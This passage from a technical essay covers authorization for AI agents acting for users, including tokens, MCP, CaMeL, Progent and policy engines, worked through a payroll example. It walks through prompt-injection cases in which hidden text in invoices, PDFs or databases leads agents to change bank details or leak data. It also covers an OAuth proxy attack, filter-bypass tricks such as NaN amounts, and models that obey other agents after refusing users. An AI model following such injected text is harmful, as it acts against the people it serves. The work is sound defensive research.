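Ana's set (*U*) has 3 actions, the assistant's has 800 and the task's (*T*) has 400. Only one action, reading Ana's record, is in all three. Without *U*, the assistant could read everyone's pay. Without *T*, it could read Ana's record but also follow the hidden instruction in the hotel invoice to change her bank details.

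The task limit therefore stops some prompt injections that a check of Ana's rights would allow. An assistant whose token only allows it to read payslips cannot change a bank account, whatever text it reads. But if Ana has asked it to copy her new account number from a letter, the token must allow the change, so it would not stop a false number in the letter.

The rule covers only what a program does for a user. For its own work, such as the Tymshare compiler's statistics, a program needs a separate token in its own name.

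*T* is the hardest of the three sets to determine because nobody has a list of the actions that "sort out my expenses" requires, whereas the company keeps lists of what Ana and the assistant may do. Surapani and colleagues point out that a typical scope such as `files.read` contains no purpose, no list of relevant documents or permitted recipients, and no instruction to expire when the task is done.

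In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, Nik Kale describes an agent asked by a user to summarize a PDF. Hidden text in the PDF leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Every credential is valid and the delegation chain is complete, although the user asked for neither action. Kale proposes that the software around the model sign a short fingerprint of the user's request together with the operation it calls for. Each tool would then refuse any other operation. This would stop the email address change, provided the software chose the operation before the model read the PDF. As described, though, the fingerprint covers the operation but not its arguments, so it would not catch a false account number in a permitted operation.

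### Audience restriction and MCP

A token that names Ana is also worth stealing. Suppose the assistant uses an outside MCP server to book hotels and sends it a token that the payroll service would also accept. The server's operator could use it to read Ana's payslip. Audience restriction prevents this by naming one service in the token's `aud` field, so that every other service refuses the token. A companion standard, RFC 8707, lets a program specify the intended service when it requests a token.

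The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to name the server in this way and requires servers to reject tokens issued for any other recipient. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) describes the revision as a response to earlier audience-confusion and confused-deputy failures.

An MCP server also must not forward the token it received. If the payroll team's server needs to call the payroll service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token for that call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The payroll service might rely on a check of the forwarded token that the server never made. Its log might record the wrong program as the source of the request, and any request limits tied to a token's audience would stop working. If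 several services accepted the same token, an attacker who took over one service could use the token at the others.

Token exchange is one way to get the second token while keeping Ana's name in it. But the rules against forwarding don't specify whose authority the second token should carry. A server could check Ana's token correctly, discard it and call the payroll service with its own service account. That server could still be a confused deputy, even though it didn't forward her token.

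The protocol can also make an assistant's access grow during a session. When a call needs more access than the current token allows, the server can list the missing scopes in its reply. The client then requests a new token with those scopes plus all those it requested before, to avoid losing access it still needs. If Ana updates her bank details in the morning, the assistant's token may still allow such changes when it reads an invoice in the afternoon. This saves her from repeated approval screens, but it undermines the task limit.

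Authorization remains optional in MCP, and servers that run as local programs on the user's machine take credentials from their environment instead, which is ambient authority again. Many operators evidently have more basic problems than deciding whose identity a token should carry. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 of the tested servers that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw.

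### The MCP proxy

Model Context Protocol uses the term "confused deputy" for a specific attack on proxies. A proxy here is an MCP server that connects many AI applications to another company's service, such as an online calendar. The calendar company knows the proxy by a single client ID, whichever application is behind it. The attack has five steps:

1. Ana connects a legitimate application through the proxy. The calendar company asks if the proxy may use her calendar, she agrees, and her browser stores a cookie that records her consent.
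2. An attacker registers a new application with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send the result of a sign-in. The attacker then sends Ana a link that starts one.
3. Ana clicks the link. The calendar company finds the cookie for the proxy's ID and skips the consent page.
4. The proxy receives the calendar company's approval, creates a code for the new application and sends it to the attacker's address.
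5. The attacker trades the code for a token and uses the proxy to reach the calendar as Ana.

Ana consented to the proxy but not to the attacker's application, and the calendar company could not tell the two apart. The rules therefore require a proxy to record which applications each user has approved, and to show its own consent page before it forwards a sign-in from an application the user has not yet approved. The external ID on AWS solves a similar problem by distinguishing between a provider's customers.

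### Transaction tokens

If a request passes through dozens of internal services, exchanging a token before every call adds work at every step. A transaction token instead stays with the request throughout. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) describe this method in *Transaction Tokens*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The first service to receive Ana's request trades her access token for a signed transaction token. Each later service verifies the signature and passes the token on unchanged.

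The token identifies the user and the purpose, and can include details of the original request. In an example from Tulshibagwale and colleagues, a customer is buying 100 Microsoft shares, and the token lasts six minutes. If a compromised service along the way tried to buy 1,000, the next service could detect that the number did not match the one in the token.

For the payroll company, this would catch a service that changed Ana's request for record 217 into one for 218. If Ana asked for 218, the token would correctly contain 218, and the payroll service would still have to check whether employee 1042 may read that record. The assistant is a harder case because Ana's question reaches it in ordinary language, with no record number for the first service to copy into the token.

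The draft limits scope more strictly than token exchange does. A transaction token's scope must not exceed that of the token it came from, and the issuer must refuse the request if it cannot determine the original scope. A replacement token may reduce the permitted actions but never add to them.

It restricts the audience less, because a transaction token is valid throughout the organization's internal network. A service that receives Ana's token could present it to any other service there until it expires. In comments on an earlier version, a reviewer named Dmitry raised the possibility of limiting tokens to particular services. A service can also record each token's number and reject a token that has already been used, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always feasible when several copies of a service share no memory.

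A program without a user's token may name the user in an unsigned message. The issuer authenticates the program, decides whether to accept the name and signs the result. Later services receive a validly signed name that the program chose. This is safe only if the company strictly limits which programs may do it.

By late November 2026, the IETF working group had agreed on the draft, then in its eleventh revision, and planned to submit it in December to the IESG, the committee that approves standards. A related method carries a user's identity between organizations, where transaction tokens are not valid. The IESG had approved that method by June, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

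The proposals for AI agents are much less settled. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) keeps the user in `sub`, puts the agent in `act` and adds a field for the current agent and the number of handovers. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards provide no way to represent programs acting for a user that is consistent across different kinds of token. Both are individual drafts that no working group has adopted, and they were due to expire in November unless renewed.

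This inconsistency could cause errors. In Raut's design, `act` always names the agent that obtained the original access token, even after that agent hands the work to another. In the token exchange standard, the outermost `act` names the current actor. A payroll service that interpreted Raut's token according to the standard would therefore check the assistant's permissions, even though the request came from the second agent.

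### Tokens that a holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to request a narrower token from the authorization server. A macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting a server. The holder adds conditions, called caveats, that no later recipient can remove.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short signature from a message and a secret key. It is practical to compute the signature but not to work backwards from it to the key. The payroll service chooses a secret key *K* and signs the token's identifier. Each new condition is then signed with the previous signature as the key:

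*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, condition *i*)

The token contains the identifier, the conditions and only the latest signature. Suppose the payroll service issues the assistant a token with the condition "employee 1042". The assistant adds "read only" and "before 14:05" and passes the token to the second agent. To remove "before 14:05", the second agent would need the previous signature, which it cannot recover from the latest one. The payroll service knows *K*, so it can recompute the whole series of signatures, compare the last one with the token's and check that every condition holds.

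A macaroon is close to a capability in Hardy's sense, but it is a bearer token unless one of its conditions ties it to a particular program. Surapani and colleagues note that a condition is useful only if the service checking the token can interpret that condition. For example, the payroll service can check "before 14:05" but not "only if Ana would approve".

### When one agent hands work to another

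Surapani and colleagues describe how a task that should only read data can end in a payment:

1. A user asks an assistant to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the emails contains text asking for a payment.
3. The assistant passes the request to a finance agent, without stating that the original task was read-only.
4. The finance agent calls the payment service with its own credential, which allows payments.
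5. The payment service authenticates the finance agent and pays.

The user delegated read access, but two steps later the chain had write access, even though nobody stole or forged anything. This happened because the finance agent's credential replaced the user's authority.

If the assistant had instead passed on a token for reading invoices, the payment service would have rejected the payment. But this works only if the finance agent cannot fall back on its own credential. An agent that holds both the user's token and its own credential has two sources of authority, like the Tymshare compiler, so the payment service has to require a user's token for any payment an agent makes on a user's behalf.

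The second model in a chain may also be less cautious than the first. Researchers reported in 2025 that some models carried out harmful requests from another agent after refusing the same requests from a user. One plausible reason is that a message from another agent often takes the place of the user's instructions in the second model's prompt. A company that tests an assistant only by typing requests into it would miss this behavior.

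*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) provides related but weaker evidence. The researchers gave two small open models 45 tasks containing malicious instructions. Fifteen of these instructions arrived in messages from other agents. Qwen2.5-7B attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 tasks, so it must have obeyed at least 12 of the agents' messages. Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44 tasks, so it must have obeyed at least 14. The researchers did not test the same requests as user messages, so the experiment does not establish that the models trusted agents more than users.

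### Delegation Without Trust

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls the model. A system passes their test if the agent still cannot exceed the authority delegated to it. They found no built-in limits on delegated authority in the default settings of three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. MCP did better because of its audience restriction and short-lived tokens, but it has no mechanism for narrowing access at each handover.

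They then wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent's workload identity. The broker checks the token on every tool call before allowing it.

In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised second agent could take an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a single broad bearer token. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. It took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, negligible next to the time a language model needs.

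These results show that the program works as designed, but they provide little evidence about real companies. The 1.5 reflects how small the researchers made the delegated tasks, and the 8,100 how many actions they invented. Any sound signature scheme should reject random forgeries. The test used a scripted agent instead of a live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The more useful finding is that access through the broker depends on the size of the task, so it does not grow as the company adds tools. Dantuluri and Sundi also confirmed that a stolen token works if the attacker can also present the victim's workload identity.

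### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a similar design with live models and reported more about where it fails. In DelegateGuard, each agent holds a capability that specifies a purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to and how many more times it may delegate. An agent can create a capability for another agent only if:

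- the purpose is the same or part of the original one;
- the data, operations and destinations are each a subset of its own;
- the number of further delegations is smaller.

If the user cancels the task, every capability derived from it stops working. In the paper's main example, an assistant summarizes a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to a second agent, which may send text only to the user. The contract contains a hidden clause with instructions to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The second agent might try to do this, but DelegateGuard blocks the attempt because that address was never a permitted destination.

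The researchers ran five office workflows, such as triaging email and reviewing code, with scripted agents and several defences:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on where each kind of data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains secret data | 0% | 20% |
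| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

With a live Qwen2.5-7B model, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9.

By this measure, DelegateGuard was no better than a fixed list. It did better on ten other attacks, blocking all of them while the fixed list blocked none. In five, an agent tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

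All the remaining leaks came from the code review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this type can prevent such leaks, because a monitor that ignores the content of messages must allow a comment that contains a secret whenever it would allow a harmless one. Some other software has to examine the comment.

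The initial grant matters just as much. When the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard worked exactly as before, and each later capability was a correct subset of the initial grant, but that grant was too broad.

### Absent users, long tasks and old systems

Some requests, such as the monthly pay run, don't come from a user. For these, a transaction token can name the program itself in `sub` and carry a scope limited to that job. The draft also allows a scheduled program to request a token for a user it selects. That is reasonable for a report Ana has scheduled, but it also lets the program act as employees who aren't present to notice.

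A task may also last longer than its token. If Ana asks the assistant to collect missing receipts over the next three weeks, a one-minute token isn't enough on its own. Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new tokens, when a program must keep working after the user has gone. The server can then check at each renewal that Ana still works for the company and hasn't cancelled the task. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking users for approval too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants, which defeat the purpose of asking. I think it makes sense to renew read access automatically but ask Ana again before anything that moves money.

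An older payroll database may accept only one shared login and be unable to interpret Ana's token. The company can put a gateway in front of it that verifies the token, checks that she may read the record and then uses the shared login. This is still the trusted subsystem that Meier and colleagues described, but the gateway checks access to individual records so that each application doesn't have to. The gateway protects the records only if no other program has the password. It also has to log which user made each request, because the database will still record every query under the same name.

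The rule helps least when users have too many rights themselves. If a payroll clerk may read and change all 400 records, the clerk's rights barely restrict the assistant. When the clerk asks for Ana's October pay, the intersection of those rights with `payslip.read` still contains all 400 records. To limit access to Ana's record, the token must also name it, and the software must take the record number from the clerk's request before the model reads anything an outsider could have written. The company could also reduce the clerk's own rights, for instance to the departments the clerk handles, which would limit the damage from a manipulated assistant or a dishonest clerk.

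## Checking each request where the resource is held

Passing Ana's identity along the chain helps only if a program compares it with the record requested. The payroll service is the natural place for this comparison because every request for a pay record ends there, whether it comes from the assistant, the old portal or a program added later. The service has to check each call before it takes effect, using the actual record number, amount or account. This check, called per-call authorization, works only if neither the caller nor the language model can influence the software that makes the decision.

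### Decision and enforcement points

Engineers usually divide this check between two components. A policy enforcement point intercepts each request and lets it through or stops it. A policy decision point receives a description of the request from the enforcement point, applies the organization's rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The payroll company could put an enforcement point at the start of the payroll service's code and let several services share one decision point, which would keep the rules in one place.

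When Ana asks about her October pay, the description would contain the user (employee 1042), the program acting for her (the assistant), the action (reading) and the record (217). The decision point can then apply the intersection rule to those values.

Mellafe Zuvic audited three agent frameworks and found no such check in their defaults. The audit lists three places to put one: in the application's own code, in a small proxy beside the application, or in a gateway that all tool calls share. Each gives the same protection as long as every call that changes something passes through the check. That condition is easy to break. A check in the payroll service covers requests from the portal, which a check inside the assistant would miss, and requests from programs that connect to the service directly, which a gateway would miss.

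### A payroll rule in Cedar

A developer could write the company's rules as "if" statements in the payroll service, but they become hard to review once they are scattered through the code of many services. A policy language keeps them separate. *Cedar* (2024) describes one from Amazon Web Services, in which a rule specifies a principal, an action, a resource and any conditions. Two rules for the payroll company might be:

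```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"readPayRecord",
  resource
)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"changeTaxCode",
  resource
)
when { context.actor == "assistant" };
```

The `permit` rule lets employees read pay records they own, and the `forbid` rule stops the assistant from changing anyone's tax code. Cedar denies a request if no `permit` rule matches it or if any `forbid` rule does, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). When Ana asks for record 218, which Ben owns, no `permit` rule matches, so Cedar denies the request however she or the model worded it.

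A rule can also fail to run, for example because it refers to information that the request lacks. Cedar then ignores that rule. Ignoring a `permit` rule can't grant access, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can let through a request that should be denied. If a developer forgets to send `actor`, Cedar ignores the rule about tax codes, and another rule may allow the change. Cedar's validator can find such errors in advance if requests have the form the developers declared. Another tool translates rules into logical formulas and can prove that two sets of rules are equivalent, so a company can check that tidying up its rules won't change anyone's access.

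*Cedar* also compares the Cedar language with OpenFGA and with Rego, the Open Policy Agent project's language. It reports that Cedar performs far better and is at least as readable. However, it calls the readability judgement subjective, and the company that developed Cedar made the comparison.

### Relationships and speed

Ownership is an easy condition because each pay record has one owner. The company may also want managers to read the pay of people in their departments, and managers change. Google built a system called Zanzibar for permissions of this kind. It stores each permission as a relationship in the form `object#relation@user`, as kt, in *Google Zanzibar Deep Dive*, explains. If Ben is employee 1043 and works in sales, the company might store:

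```
record:218#owner@employee:1043
record:218#reader@department:sales#manager
department:sales#manager@employee:1077
```

The middle line lets whoever manages the sales department read Ben's record, and the last line identifies that manager. When employee 1077 asks for record 218, the system follows the two lines and allows the request. If somebody else takes over the department, an administrator replaces the last line, and the old manager loses access to the pay of everyone in sales.

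Speed was the main argument for shared service accounts in 2002, and engineers still raise it against checking every request. Google's experience had largely answered this objection by 2019. *Zanzibar* reports that Google's authorization system stored trillions of access control lists and handled millions of requests per second for services including Calendar, Drive and YouTube, answering 95% of requests in under 10 milliseconds. The system also respected the order of users' actions. If the company removed a manager and then added a raise to Ben's record, the system would not use an outdated copy of the permissions and show the former manager the new salary. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against relying on remembered checks because permissions can change.

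The delay is even less noticeable when a language model handles the request. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) measured an agent that took 2.92 seconds to handle a simple request without any permission system and 3.04 seconds with the paper's system. Across the paper's tests, the system added 1–6% to the time taken. A Zanzibar check of 10 milliseconds would add about 0.3% to the simple request. Delay can still be a problem for a page of search results, where a service may have to check hundreds of records before showing one screen.

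### One payout through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, combines a decision point and an enforcement point for tool calls. Suppose a manager has approved Ana's claim for a $240 hotel bill, and the assistant has a tool for paying approved claims. Hidden text in the invoice gives the attacker's account number, and the model writes this call:

`{"tool": "pay_claim", "arguments": {"amount": 240, "account": "acct_7731"}}`

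ScopeGate has five stages:

1. **Scope.** The company's policy must list the tool. It lists `pay_claim`, so the call continues. ScopeGate refuses any tool that is missing from the policy, including a misspelt one.
2. **Allowed values.** The policy also lists the accounts that may receive money. `acct_7731` is not among them, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs. A call with Ana's own account would continue.
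3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and a limit, say $500.
4. **Repeat protection.** The application, and not the model, must have attached an identifier for this particular payment. A payment service can use it to recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only a call that has passed all the other stages. If the check itself fails with an error, ScopeGate refuses the call, whereas Cedar would skip the faulty rule.

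If the list of accounts included all 400 employees' accounts, ScopeGate would accept Ben's account for Ana's claim, because its published procedure compares the account with the list and not with the signed-in user. To prevent this, the company would have to load a separate list for each session, containing only the signed-in user's account. The ceiling applies to each payment separately, so ten different payments of $500 would all pass.

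### How much the tests prove

Mellafe Zuvic tried a fixed set of 48 ways around the checks, such as invisible characters, lookalike letters, values of the wrong type and missing identifiers. ScopeGate allowed none of them, but an earlier prototype had a flaw that let it accept "not a number" (NaN), a special value in many programming languages, as an amount. The prototype refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

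In another test, a language model attacked ScopeGate 40 times and received the reason for each refusal. Twenty-nine of the attempts were unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Nine others were malformed, and two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. It also allowed all ten calls in a separate test of legitimate requests.

These numbers are small. Even if the 29 unauthorized calls were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. Ten legitimate calls without a refusal would be compatible with ScopeGate refusing a quarter of all legitimate calls. The attacks were not a random sample, and the person who chose the 48 fixed ones also wrote the software. With a deterministic check, whether any way around it exists matters more than the success rate. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that the results hold only for these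 attacks and this budget.

*The Same Zero* (2026) reports a larger test of a similar control, a gate that compared recipients with a fixed list. The test used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Over 576 runs per defence, the gate reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5%, but completed tasks also fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. The test exposed several gaps in the gate. The three attacks that still succeeded all changed the user's password. The gate looked for recipients in fields such as `recipient` and `to`, while the email tool used `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, a mistake much like the one in AWS AppSync. It also blocked a legitimate payment to a user's new landlord, whose account was not on the list.

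### Where the rules and facts come from

The list of accounts protects Ana because hidden text can change the account in a call but not the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation. If the company let the assistant add new suppliers to the list from the invoices it reads, an attacker could send one invoice to get on the list and a second to request a payment, which would then pass the check.

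The facts that a rule uses need the same protection. The Cedar rule for pay records compares an owner with a principal, so the payroll service has to take the owner from its own database and the principal from the signed token. It must not take either from anything the model has written.

Taken literally, Mellafe Zuvic's requirement also excludes a policy that a model drafts and an administrator approves. That seems stricter than necessary, and many companies will want the help because writing rules is slow. But the administrator then has to actually review the draft before approving it, because nothing else stops whatever the model read from influencing the policy.

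### Allowed actions that the user did not request

If the policy lets Ana change her bank details to any account, none of these checks would stop the assistant from changing them because of the instruction in the invoice. Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorization decision should be based on both who delegated authority to whom and where the content that prompted the action came from. The payroll rules in Cedar use only the delegation.

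CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses both. It builds on a two-model design from 2023 by the software developer Simon Willison. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, a privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the outside text but cannot call tools. If Ana asks the assistant to file a claim for her hotel invoice, the program might be:

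```
invoice = read_attachment("invoice.pdf")
total = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
file_claim(employee=1042, amount=total)
```

The privileged model writes this program before anything opens the invoice. A hidden instruction to change Ana's bank account may alter the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that changes a bank account. The instruction can affect only the value of `total`.

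An attacker sometimes needs to change only a value. In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and the program would send the document there. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Derived values inherit these labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule, which might allow an email only if the address came from a trusted source and otherwise require the user's approval.

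CaMeL's designers call these labels "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, the labels do not grant access to anything. The method is closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied, and it has a similar weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Garby, Gordon and Sands that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even though untrusted data determined which branch of the program set it.

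CaMeL's rules also apply to one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. With it, the payroll company could require every program that changes bank details to notify the employee afterwards. The check covers all paths through the program, but it simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

### An attack across several CaMeL agents

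Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents protected by CaMeL can become unsafe when they work together. They connected three such agents and asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

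The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the text in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. The researchers prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is open to this attack if one of their tools returns untrusted text.

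Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. The interpreter rejects an instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

No attacks succeeded against one of the models, GPT-5.5, when it had no defence either. *The Same Zero* warns that identical attack rates can come with different guarantees, as they do here. GPT-5.5 ignored the attacks in the test but might follow a better one. Multi-CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps to the plan, provided its interpreter tracks values correctly. But the researchers ran it with no rules about values, so their configuration would not have protected the document meant for Bob.

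### Permissions limited to a task

Two other systems let an agent revise its plan as it works but limit its permissions to what the task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules about tools and their arguments. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the right Slack account, the model narrows the posting rule to that account. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the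 rule does not take effect without approval. A logic solver, which is not a language model, compares each proposal with the current rules. Progent automatically applies a proposal that only removes permissions, but requires approval for one that adds any.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%. Approval was automatic in these tests, to simulate a careless user. This makes the tests harsh in one respect, but the results do not measure the guarantee, because nothing prevents the rules from expanding and the low rates therefore depend on the model that writes them. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

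MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, chooses an agent's permissions with an optimization program instead of a model. It takes the permissions that services such as Gmail already offer and works out which ones include others. When the agent submits a plan, the program finds the set of permissions that covers it with the lowest total weight, where a permission's weight is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new permissions. When the researchers applied the same method to existing products, they found that ChatGPT's Gmail connection had requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

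In Google Calendar, more than one permission can authorize 24 of the 37 operations, so two different sets of permissions might equally count as the "least". *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their answer is unique. MiniScope also relies on the service's own permissions, so if Ana lets the assistant send email, it may send any message to anyone, whereas Progent can restrict the recipient.

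### What the defences cost in completed tasks

It matters how many ordinary tasks an agent still completes under a defence, because a defence that blocked everything would stop every attack. CaMeL often fails at these tasks because its privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. The model can prepare alternatives but cannot add a step it did not foresee, so an assistant using CaMeL could not carry out a request such as "do whatever the hotel's email asks".

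*Kairos* (2026) instead uses software at the boundary between the agent and its tools to refuse an unwanted action and tell the agent to continue with the rest of the task. It reports that the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when not under attack. Its CaMeL figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues' results with CaMeL on each agent separately.

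| Defence | Model | Kind of task | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-5.5 | Managing industrial equipment | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | Managing industrial equipment | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.5 | AgentDojo, divided among several agents | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, divided among several agents | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo | 82.7% | 85.1% |

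The newer model lost much less than the older one, probably because it is better at planning ahead. But these results exclude the effect of CaMeL's rules about values, which are its strongest protection and also reduce the number of tasks it completes the most. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its rules switched on. The paper's own agent, which performed about as well as CaMeL without rules, completed roughly twice as many.

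Shi and colleagues report that Progent left task success largely unchanged. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo. Progent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, while CaMeL completed only 29 but allowed none of 629 attacks. For MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and requests for approval, but not completed tasks.

Open-ended tasks are harder for all these designs. When the agent had to work out the steps as it went, Kairos completed 51.7% of tasks without an attack, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%. Under attack, it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. *AgentDyn* (2026) similarly found that when tasks changed during the work, GPT-4o completed far fewer of them with the tested defences than without any. Most of those defences had low attack success rates on these tasks mainly because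 they blocked too much.

### Asking the user

Most of these systems ask the user when no rule determines whether to allow a request. Zhu and colleagues report that some existing products ask before every tool call, some only before risky ones, and some once, when the user connects a service. Agents that people build for themselves may never ask.

The MiniScope paper estimates the burden of its prompts by simulating three months of requests to a Gmail assistant. Depending on the type of user, 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt. The simulated security-conscious user saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each operation separately. No real people took part, so the simulation measures how often MiniScope would interrupt someone, not whether they would notice an attack.

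Suppose Ana makes ten requests a day for 220 working days. At 18%, she would answer about 400 prompts a year. Nearly all of them would be legitimate, so approving without reading would almost always turn out fine. Willison warns that people in this position start saying yes to everything. He gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

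Fewer and more specific prompts would help. A prompt to let the assistant "manage your payment settings" gives Ana nothing to check. A prompt with the new account number, and a note that it came from the hotel's invoice and differs from the one on file, would give her a good reason to refuse. The enforcement point has to generate that prompt from the actual call and the labels on its values. If the model writes it, the hidden text in the invoice can influence the description too.

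### What per-call rules cannot judge

Every system here depends on someone writing the right rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is wary of any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when writing them. If a `permit` rule is missing, default deny refuses the request and somebody will complain. Nobody complains about a rule that is too broad, so the company may learn of it only after an attack.

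Requests that are each correctly allowed can also, together, reveal information that the rules forbid. Suppose an analyst at the payroll company may see average salaries by department but not anyone's individual pay. In October, the ten people in sales earn an average of $50,000, or $500,000 in total. Ben leaves, and in November the average for the remaining nine is $49,000, or $441,000 in total. If nobody else's pay has changed, Ben earned $59,000. The rules allowed both requests, and an assistant could make hundreds like them in a minute.

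*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call and keeping an agent to least privilege over time. To prevent the disclosure of Ben's pay, the decision point would have to store earlier answers and check what a new one would reveal when combined with them. The stored answers would have to cover all agents, since one might hold names and employee numbers while another holds employee numbers and salaries. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations when a company designs its permissions, before any agent runs. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated access among the main unsolved problems.

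Free text is also difficult to check because an email can say anything, whereas a rule can compare an account number with a list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent may send email, a planted instruction can make it put sensitive data into a plausible message. CaMeL's labels can stop some of this, for example by blocking an email that contains Ben's salary unless the recipient is allowed to see it.

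Labels do not help if the harm is in a message's meaning. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to reply to a hotel that has overcharged her, and hidden text in the hotel's last email leads the model to write that she accepts the charge. The recipient is correct, the message contains no secrets, and Ana did ask for a reply. No rule could tell from the recipient and the labels that she does not accept the charge, though a rule could require her to read every message before it goes out.
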